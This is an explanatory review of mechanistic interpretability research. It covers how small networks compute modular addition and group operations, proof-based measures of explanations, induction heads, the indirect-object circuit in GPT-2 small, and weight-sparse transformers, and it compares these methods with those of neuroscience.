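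$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. Its input phase $\phi$ sets the rectangle's position, and its output phase is almost exactly $2\phi$, the same doubling that He and colleagues observed. Their experiments also support the idea that the computation relies on the absolute value. When they replaced ReLU in a trained network with the absolute value or the square, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used a linear function or a cube, which lack the symmetry of an absolute value, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than chance.

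Yip and colleagues then found, unexpectedly, that the clock formula fitted the full logits of their pizza network better than the pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variance against 86%. This happened because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which helps the right answer exactly where the pizza method is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had also seen these doubled frequencies, but thought they hardly affected the predictions.

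If a pizza network can produce clock-like outputs, the network identified as a clock may not be one, as Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, analysing all the neurons of one frequency together, before ReLU. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions and formed the filled disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the neurons of both types responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that a pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

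This is strong evidence that the two networks have the same first step. Their outputs still differ in the ways Zhong and colleagues measured, so whether the networks use two algorithms depends partly on how much detail one counts as part of an algorithm.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use a coarse description that covers all the variants. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. According to the paper, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though without sharp boundaries, and the network combines these sets.

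The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network uses should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this held in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which uses every frequency. The agreement across so many networks supports the theory. But a looser description is also easier to match, and this one doesn't specify how any particular network computes its candidate sets.

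### Shuffles instead of clocks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five objects form another group. Performing two shuffles in a row has the same effect as a single shuffle, but unlike in addition, the order matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks trained on any group use a generalised version of the clock. Each shuffle can be represented by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one shuffle after the other. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations. On this account, the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with each candidate answer.

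*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined the same kind of network on the same task but argued that its neurons sort the shuffles into families called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first object to the third place. In this explanation, which differs from the earlier one, each neuron helps rule out one family, and together the neurons leave a single answer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together. The matrix account didn't explain the multiplication itself, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, some of which would give wrong answers. Neither included the fact that each matrix rearranges the same small set of vectors. For shuffles of four objects, these vectors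 can be the corners of a tetrahedron. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set.

This also solved the old puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices for the shuffles of five objects much more often than another of the same size. The common set needs five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

Ablation and similar tests can refute an explanation, but passing them is weaker support than it seems. The coset account had passed a series of these tests. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the account could not be true, and the effects went in the same direction as before.

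### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Wu and colleagues found the gaps by trying to turn the explanations into proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which aims to prove that a particular trained network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Running the network on every input would prove this without any understanding of how it works, but the computation would be very long. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of the cases. By this standard, an explanation is good if it leads to a short proof of a figure close to the true accuracy.

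More precisely, Gross and colleagues write a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and they prove once that for every network $M$ of the given design

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M)$$

The length of the proof is then roughly the number of arithmetic operations that $C$ performs. If the explanation behind $C$ is wrong about a network, the inequality still holds, but $C$ returns a low number.

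They tried this on transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, using one attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The results are averages over 151 trained networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
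| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation of the head | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores further | about 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The proofs after it lose much more, even though the networks' true accuracy is the same throughout.

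The losses come from leftover weights that the explanation doesn't cover. The table of attention scores in these networks consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The rest looks like noise and has little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. If a hundred leftover terms each add or subtract 1 at random, the total is typically around 10. But unless we can show that the terms can't all have the same sign, a proof has to allow for a total of 100.

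The table is also a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. Multiplying the matrices out and checking the result avoids this problem but makes the proof longer again. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. If so, the problem would get worse with every added layer. They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst one.

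Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the shuffles of five objects. Using their explanation, they proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. They could prove nothing about most of the rest, and when they inspected those networks, they found that many deviated from the explanation. Using the coset account, they could prove nothing about any network. This doesn't show that the account is false, because a good explanation can also fail to yield a result if it is translated badly into a proof.

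In modular addition, Yip and colleagues proved that the neurons' sum differs from the exact integral by at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual difference, measured by trying every input, was 3% to 5%. So even in the most studied toy task, a short proof gives a bound much looser than the measured error.

Researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main obstacle to using them on larger models. The paper explores whether a learned dictionary of features could do part of this work. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the more modest goal of proving that a mechanism found on one input persists on similar inputs. It demonstrates the multi-layer version of its method on an artificial transformer with up to four layers.

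### What makes this task easy to decode

Mathematicians knew how to add on a circle long before anyone trained a network to do it. When Nanda and colleagues saw periodic weights, the Fourier transform was the obvious tool, and the identities they needed were in standard textbooks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), which found the same kind of algorithm in a network that reads its inputs one after another, gives this as the reason for choosing the task. Even closely related tasks are harder to interpret. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) looked at other operations with remainders, not all of which have a known formula to search for, and fell back on general measures of how wave-like the weights are. Researchers also have no textbook formula to search for when a network's task is to continue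 an English sentence.

Researchers can also test a network on every possible input, all 12,769 pairs, which is how they established nearly every percentage above. Having the complete data helps theoretical work too. He and colleagues trained most of their networks on every pair, and so did *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026). GPT-2 small, by contrast, has 2.5 billion possible sequences of just two tokens.

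Finally, the network does only one task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, shows how much this could matter. Wang and colleagues had proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Adhikari trained tiny transformers on that task alone, and one with a single layer, two heads and no MLP solved it perfectly. One head raised the scores of both names, and the other raised the right name's score and lowered the wrong one's. With only one head, the network gave each name a probability of about one half.

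Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be so complicated because the models have to do many things at once. The experiment fits that idea but can't isolate that cause, because the task was also simpler. The network saw 60 sequences, made from six names in a fixed pattern, whereas GPT-2 small has to recognise the same situation in ordinary English.

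## Circuits found in small language models

The best-understood circuit in language models consists of only two attention heads, which together continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text.

### Induction heads

If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later, B is a good guess for the next token. In a story that has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" (treating the surname as one token), the next "Mrs" will probably be followed by "Dursley" too. A table of skip-trigrams can't capture this rule, because each entry covers three particular tokens, whereas the rule holds for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

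Elhage and colleagues found the circuit for this rule in transformers with two layers and no MLP layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token into the residual stream. The position of "Dursley" then contains a record that the previous token was "Mrs". In the second layer, an induction head computes its query from the current token, "Mrs", and its keys from these records. The query matches the key at "Dursley", so the head attends there, copies information about that token to the current position and raises the logit for "Dursley".

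In symbols, the main part of the induction head's attention score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx t_i^\top\, W\, t_{j-1}$$

where $t_i$ is the vector of the current token, $t_{j-1}$ is the vector of the token just before position $j$, and $W$ combines weights from both heads. The score is high when those two tokens match. The token at $j$ itself hardly affects whether the head attends to it, only what the head copies. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because its keys contain nothing about the preceding token.

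This mechanism is much harder to read from the weights of larger models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour. The researchers gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, a test on which memorised phrases don't help. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and raises that token's logit. The definition also covers heads that produce this behaviour through a different mechanism. In GPT-2, the researchers saw signs of one in which an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

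### How much in-context learning they explain

Language models predict the end of a long text better than the beginning because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measure it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. They followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

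The models' predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when it came up again. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Both changes could still have a common cause. For example, the models may have learned at that point how to combine heads across layers, which would make other mechanisms possible as well. So Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They replaced each key $k_j$ with a mixture of itself and the key before it,

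$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where each head learns its own $s$ between 0 and 1. A key can then contain information about the preceding token without the help of a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and in models with more layers it appeared earlier than usual.

The best evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but some of that effect could come from interactions between the heads and the MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues didn't run ablations on their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For some of these models, they had only about 15 snapshots from training. They graded their own evidence as follows:

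| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and mechanism |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

Some induction heads in large models do more than copy. In a 40-layer model, one head that passes the test on random tokens also matches words across translations. As the model reads a German sentence, the head attends to the words in the English and French versions that correspond to what comes next. Another head works on a made-up labelling task with lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention goes to earlier lines of the same category as the current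 one. These examples make it plausible that induction heads account for a lot of in-context learning in large models, but they are too few to show how much.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported ablations in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which had to learn artificial token sequences from the context alone. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before but still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence in larger models, though only for an artificial task that suits induction heads.

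Small models also make it possible to explain mathematically how the circuit forms. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer on a minimal copying task. They proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these account for how the induction head emerges. The time until it appears grows with the square of the context length.

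### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The heads fall into seven classes, listed here roughly in the order they act, with layers counted from 1.

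| Class | Heads | Layers | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 1, 4 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | 3, 5 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 4 | 6, 7 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also gives the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 8, 9 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
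| Name mover | 3 | 10, 11 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 11, 12 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 10 to 12 | Mostly copy names if the name movers are missing |

The S stands for the subject of the second clause, John. The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, and Wang and colleagues found them only after removing the ordinary name movers.

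Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It changes a head's output only along the direct route to one chosen target and holds all other heads at their original values, whereas ordinary activation patching changes the output for everything that comes later. The replacement output comes from running the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names. With the final logits as the target, they found that three heads, the name movers, strongly promote "Mary". They then made the name movers' queries the target, which led them to the S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards from there.

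Wang and colleagues also checked the proposed job of each class of heads. Name movers place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether name movers copy names in general, the researchers calculated what these heads would output if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

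The name movers would copy "John" just as readily, so the choice depends on the S-inhibition heads. Their output encodes both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from altered sentences. With a random name but the right position, the model still favoured "Mary", by 2.45 instead of the usual 3.55. With the right name but the two positions swapped, it favoured "John" by 0.99. So the circuit relies more on the repeated name's position than on the name itself. The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because adding text before the sentence made no difference.

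The induction heads in this circuit attend to "went", as expected from their definition, but the circuit uses them to locate the first "John", not to predict "went". A head's behavior on random tokens is therefore an unreliable guide to its role in a particular circuit. Wang and colleagues don't know why the model has negative name movers. They speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty when it is wrong.

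### Testing the circuit

The 26 heads preserve 87% of the full model's performance when they run without the others. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers. Its logit gap came within 0.1 of the full model's, so judged only by faithfulness, it did at least as well as the larger circuit.

Completeness is a stricter test. It requires the circuit and the model to respond similarly when they lose the same heads. Let $F$ be the average logit gap between the right and wrong names, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit. The incompleteness score is

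$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

and it should be small for every $K$. The 13-head circuit failed this test easily. For many choices of $K$ the full model did much better, because it had other heads that could take over.

The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of its heads or a whole class at a time. It did badly when they searched for the worst set to remove by adding one head at a time. Some of these sets gave scores as high as 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit gap of 3.56. They mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what they had in common. The 13-head circuit had similarly bad worst cases. The model clearly has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. There may also be worse cases that the search missed, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check.

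Minimality tests for the opposite problem, heads that don't belong in the circuit. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ for which

$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

is large, meaning that the head matters at least once certain others are gone. Every head changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size. That is a low bar, and some of the heads, especially the backups, contribute very little.

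If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating the other name as well should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried passages in which an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", came between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLP layers contribute.

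### What disappears when the network has only this task

The two-head transformer that Adhikari trained only on this task performs it without most of these classes of head. Its input is a start marker, two names, the repeated name and an end marker, and its residual stream has only eight dimensions. It has no previous-token, induction or S-inhibition heads. The last position attends directly to the names, and no pointer passes from one layer to the next.

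The calculation is close to "Mary" + "John" − "John" = "Mary". When Adhikari gave every name the same vector, the attention pattern of the head that adds both names stayed the same, so this head finds the names by position. The head that subtracts attends mainly to the third name. The two heads don't divide the work this cleanly, since the subtracting head also attends to the correct name and its output partly raises both names.

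This sum works because the repeated name always comes third, so in principle the network doesn't have to detect a repetition. In the English sentences, the second "John" can appear in many places, and GPT-2 small has to find it. When Adhikari trained the two-head network without position information, it answered only about 70% of cases correctly, and the heads no longer had separate roles.

Adhikari also trained a version with two layers and one head in each. The first layer collected information at the repeated name, and the second used that information in its queries and keys, much as heads in GPT-2 small work together across layers. One layer is enough for the task, so some steps in GPT-2 small's circuit may exist because the model has many layers rather than because it performs many tasks.

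### Training a model with few connections

Another way to get small circuits is to keep the varied training data but remove most of the connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers trained on Python code. After each weight update, the training program sets all but the largest entries in each matrix to zero. The share of weights it keeps falls over the first half of training, from all of them to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. It also limits nonzero activations to about one in four. A separate full table stores bigrams so that the sparse weights don't have to.

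With so few connections, researchers can draw circuits at a much finer scale than whole attention heads. A node is one neuron, or one of the individual numbers that a head or layer reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it, with all other nodes fixed at their average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model severely harmed its performance on that task.

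One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The opening token is either `("` or `('`. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote because it is positive for both tokens, and another identifies the type because it is positive for `("` and negative for `('`. A later attention head uses the detector neuron as its key, so it attends from the end of the string back to the opening quote. The head uses the type neuron as its value, so it copies a positive or negative number to the last position. A positive number raises the logit of `")`, and a negative one raises that of `')`.

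A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head attends equally to all earlier tokens and averages a signal present only at opening brackets. Another head activates if the average exceeds a threshold. The average falls as a list gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.05 among forty, so the model should fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues confirmed that it does in the full, unpruned model. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment beforehand. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, which suggests they may count brackets in a similar way.

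The third circuit keeps track of whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. When the code defines `current = set()`, one head copies the variable's name onto the `set()` token. When `current` appears again, another head uses the name to find that token and copies the type. An induction head depends on the same method. An earlier head labels a token with something that came before it, and a later head finds the token by its label.

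Each of these circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and Gao and colleagues had picked tasks whose circuits looked simple. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so the researchers think someone could have found it without knowing the task. They doubt that this is true of the bracket circuit, whose six main channels have 283 connections. In more complex tasks, concepts were still often spread over several nodes that also did other things.

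Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, because each neuron then has fewer connections. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even GPT-2 small has 124 million. They don't expect sparse training to produce a state-of-the-art model.

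They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change in a task about colons had a weaker effect.

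### Do the pruned circuits match the model?

Pruning only for small circuits with low loss may find a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this on two-layer sparse models trained on simple stories. Circuits were again mostly smaller in the sparse models than in a dense one, though less consistently for one of the three tasks. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word is "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same sentence about a girl. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

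Some nodes also behaved differently after pruning. In one pruned circuit, a node signalled whether a sentence was a question, which it did not do in the full model. In another, a head attended equally to every token, though it attended strongly to the name in the full model.

The most worrying result involves sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name, for which two rules give the right pronoun: match the gender of the first name, or take the opposite gender to the second. The full model can't have relied on the second rule, because it was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits did use it, and they got the same-gender sentences wrong.

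Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks using averages might give more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for the simple pronoun task would then have around 100 nodes. The criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. It is also weaker for the bracket circuit, which was used to correctly predict mistakes in the unpruned model.

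In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from the full model, without pruning it. They recorded where each removal changed the predictions and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. The rule passed if the first restoration recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and the second recovered at most 25%.

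When tested on new text, rules for when a weight matters passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled in a model by Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. One weight, for example, matters only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights still have no rule, partly because the rules cover only a few neighbouring tokens. The rules also don't describe what a weight computes.

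Limiting activations instead of weights may produce small circuits with less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer, only eight of which can be active at a time. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. It keeps 95% of that probability when all but 11 neurons are set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 are set to zero. For 14 of 15 other sentences, a circuit of at most 50 neurons did as well, and the median size was 12. However, each circuit covers a single sentence and leaves all the attention heads running, and setting so many neurons to zero risks the problems that Drori described.

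Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to measure how the cost depends on size. If $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by the width of the residual stream, and $K$ is the number of neurons that can be active at once, the loss is roughly

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. That is a modest increase, but the formula may not hold for large models trained on varied text, because all 35 models have five layers and were trained only on simple stories.

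## The comparison with neuroscience

Neuroscientists had been recording from, damaging and stimulating nerve cells for decades before anyone trained a transformer, and most experiments on artificial networks have a counterpart in their laboratories. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes mechanistic interpretability as "a sort of connectomics in artificial systems". Connectomics maps the connections between all the neurons in a brain, or in part of one, and the finished map is a connectome. The main methods pair up like this:

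| In a brain | In an artificial network | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curve: a neuron's response as a stimulus varies | Plot of activation as the input varies | What the neuron responds to |
| Lesion: destroying or silencing cells | Ablation | Whether a behaviour depends on the part |
| Stimulation: making cells fire | Activation patching | Whether changing the part's activity changes the behaviour |
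| Connectome | Weights | Which parts can influence which |

Tuning curves carry over most directly from neuroscience to artificial networks. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested AlexNet, a network that classifies images, on 362 shapes from an earlier study of V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's visual system. It found tuning in AlexNet similar to that in V4.

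The other pairs match less well. A lesion often destroys many cells at once, and other regions may take over the lost function. Ablation removes one component, and a researcher can restore it a moment later. Later heads may make up for the loss within the same run, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small, but the weights don't change. In stimulation experiments, neuroscientists often use light to make genetically modified neurons fire, whereas patching gives a component the exact activation it had on another input. The connectome and the weights differ most. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly or whether one excites or inhibits the other, while the weights contain all of this information.

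### Ten neurons that detect curves

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 much as a physiologist would study cells in the visual cortex. Many researchers doubted that such neurons detect what they seem to detect. Curves made a good test case because they are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels.

To measure the tuning curves, they rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons. The neuron's activation followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked at its preferred orientation, and as its activation fell, the next neuron's rose. Together, the ten neurons' tuning curves cover most orientations. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill the gaps.

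Photographs aren't labelled with the orientation and radius of the curves in them, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew their own curves. Some of these simple drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp corners had less effect than smooth arcs. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

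Many of the photographs that most activate neuron 379, one of the ten, show clocks, so a researcher who looked only at those photographs might call it a clock detector. To find out what in the photographs activated it, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight to neuron 379. The image they generated from the result showed curves.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing neuron 379's activations. The images that activated it most strongly almost always contained curves, and some that he had marked as unrelated had faint curves he had missed. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all.

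How much this matters depends on what one counts. A neuron's average output is

$$\int a\,p(a)\,da$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the activation $a$ occurs. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on ninety images and 300 on three, the three images contribute as much as the ninety. Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and argue that any second function would have to be rare.

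Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) used a stricter standard from signal detection. They measured how many of the objects in a category a unit responds to (its hit rate) and how often it responds to other things (its false-alarm rate). The units they tested did poorly on both, and they concluded that image classifiers don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Cammarata and colleagues chose not to report the equivalent of a hit rate, because labelling errors among the many weak activations could dominate it. Their evidence shows that a strong activation reliably indicates a curve, but it doesn't establish how often curves fail to produce one. Gale and colleagues also tested for whole objects, which are much harder to detect than curves.

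Tests that use the weights have no close counterpart in neuroscience. The wiring of the curve detectors rotates with their orientation, so an explanation of one neuron largely covers the others. Their circuit has about 50,000 weights. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues used their understanding of the wiring to build a replacement, setting the weights by hand instead of training them. On drawn curves, the hand-built neurons responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations, although they handled colour and texture less well. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the original circuit also has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

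### What interpretability researchers have that neuroscientists lack

Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, lists reasons his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron's response to millions of images, without noise or fatigue, and return to the same neurons the next day. He can also start from random pixels and adjust the image step by step until it strongly activates a neuron. Whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation, which helps separate what the neuron detects from what often appears alongside it. Neuroscientists have tried this by using an artificial network as a stand-in for a biological neuron, but the image may then contain things that only the stand-in responds to.

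Interventions can be very selective too. Olah cites experiments that removed trees or windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and one that stopped a game-playing program from detecting a particular enemy but left its other skills intact.

Different researchers can also study the same network. Anyone who downloads the standard version of InceptionV1 will find the same car detector in the same position, whereas two animals of one species have different neurons, and a neuroscientist soon loses access to the neurons of any one animal. For some models, such as Pythia, the complete training data is also public, while nobody has a comparable record of everything an animal has experienced.

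One of Olah's advantages has disappeared as language models have grown. InceptionV1 reuses the same weights at every position in an image, so its early layers contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a researcher to look at each one. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons. Transformers also reuse their weights at every token position, but Kimi K3 still has about 250 million distinct neurons, more than the primary visual cortex.

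### Lesions in a microprocessor

Good access to a system doesn't guarantee that the usual methods will explain it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, an early home computer processor that engineers understand completely. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run the original software. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

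For the lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first image. About 1,560 transistors stopped all three games when damaged, and about as many stopped none. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The chip has no *Donkey Kong* transistors, though a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some of the 186 are. Its transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as adders, which sum two numbers. Whether damage to one transistor stops a game depends on which instructions the game uses, so the result is unlikely to carry over to other games.

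Brown (2014) had made a similar point with a parable in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and finds that those with a faulty display all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but this doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

Tuning curves were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, and found transistors whose spike rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five transistors they displayed had a direct role in setting that brightness. The transistors' activity probably differed between stages of the game, as the brightness did. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms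 that resembled brain waves but were only by-products of the computation.

Even the perfect wiring diagram did little to explain how the chip works. A program that sorted the transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. The simulation required the diagram, but it reproduces the chip's behaviour without explaining it.

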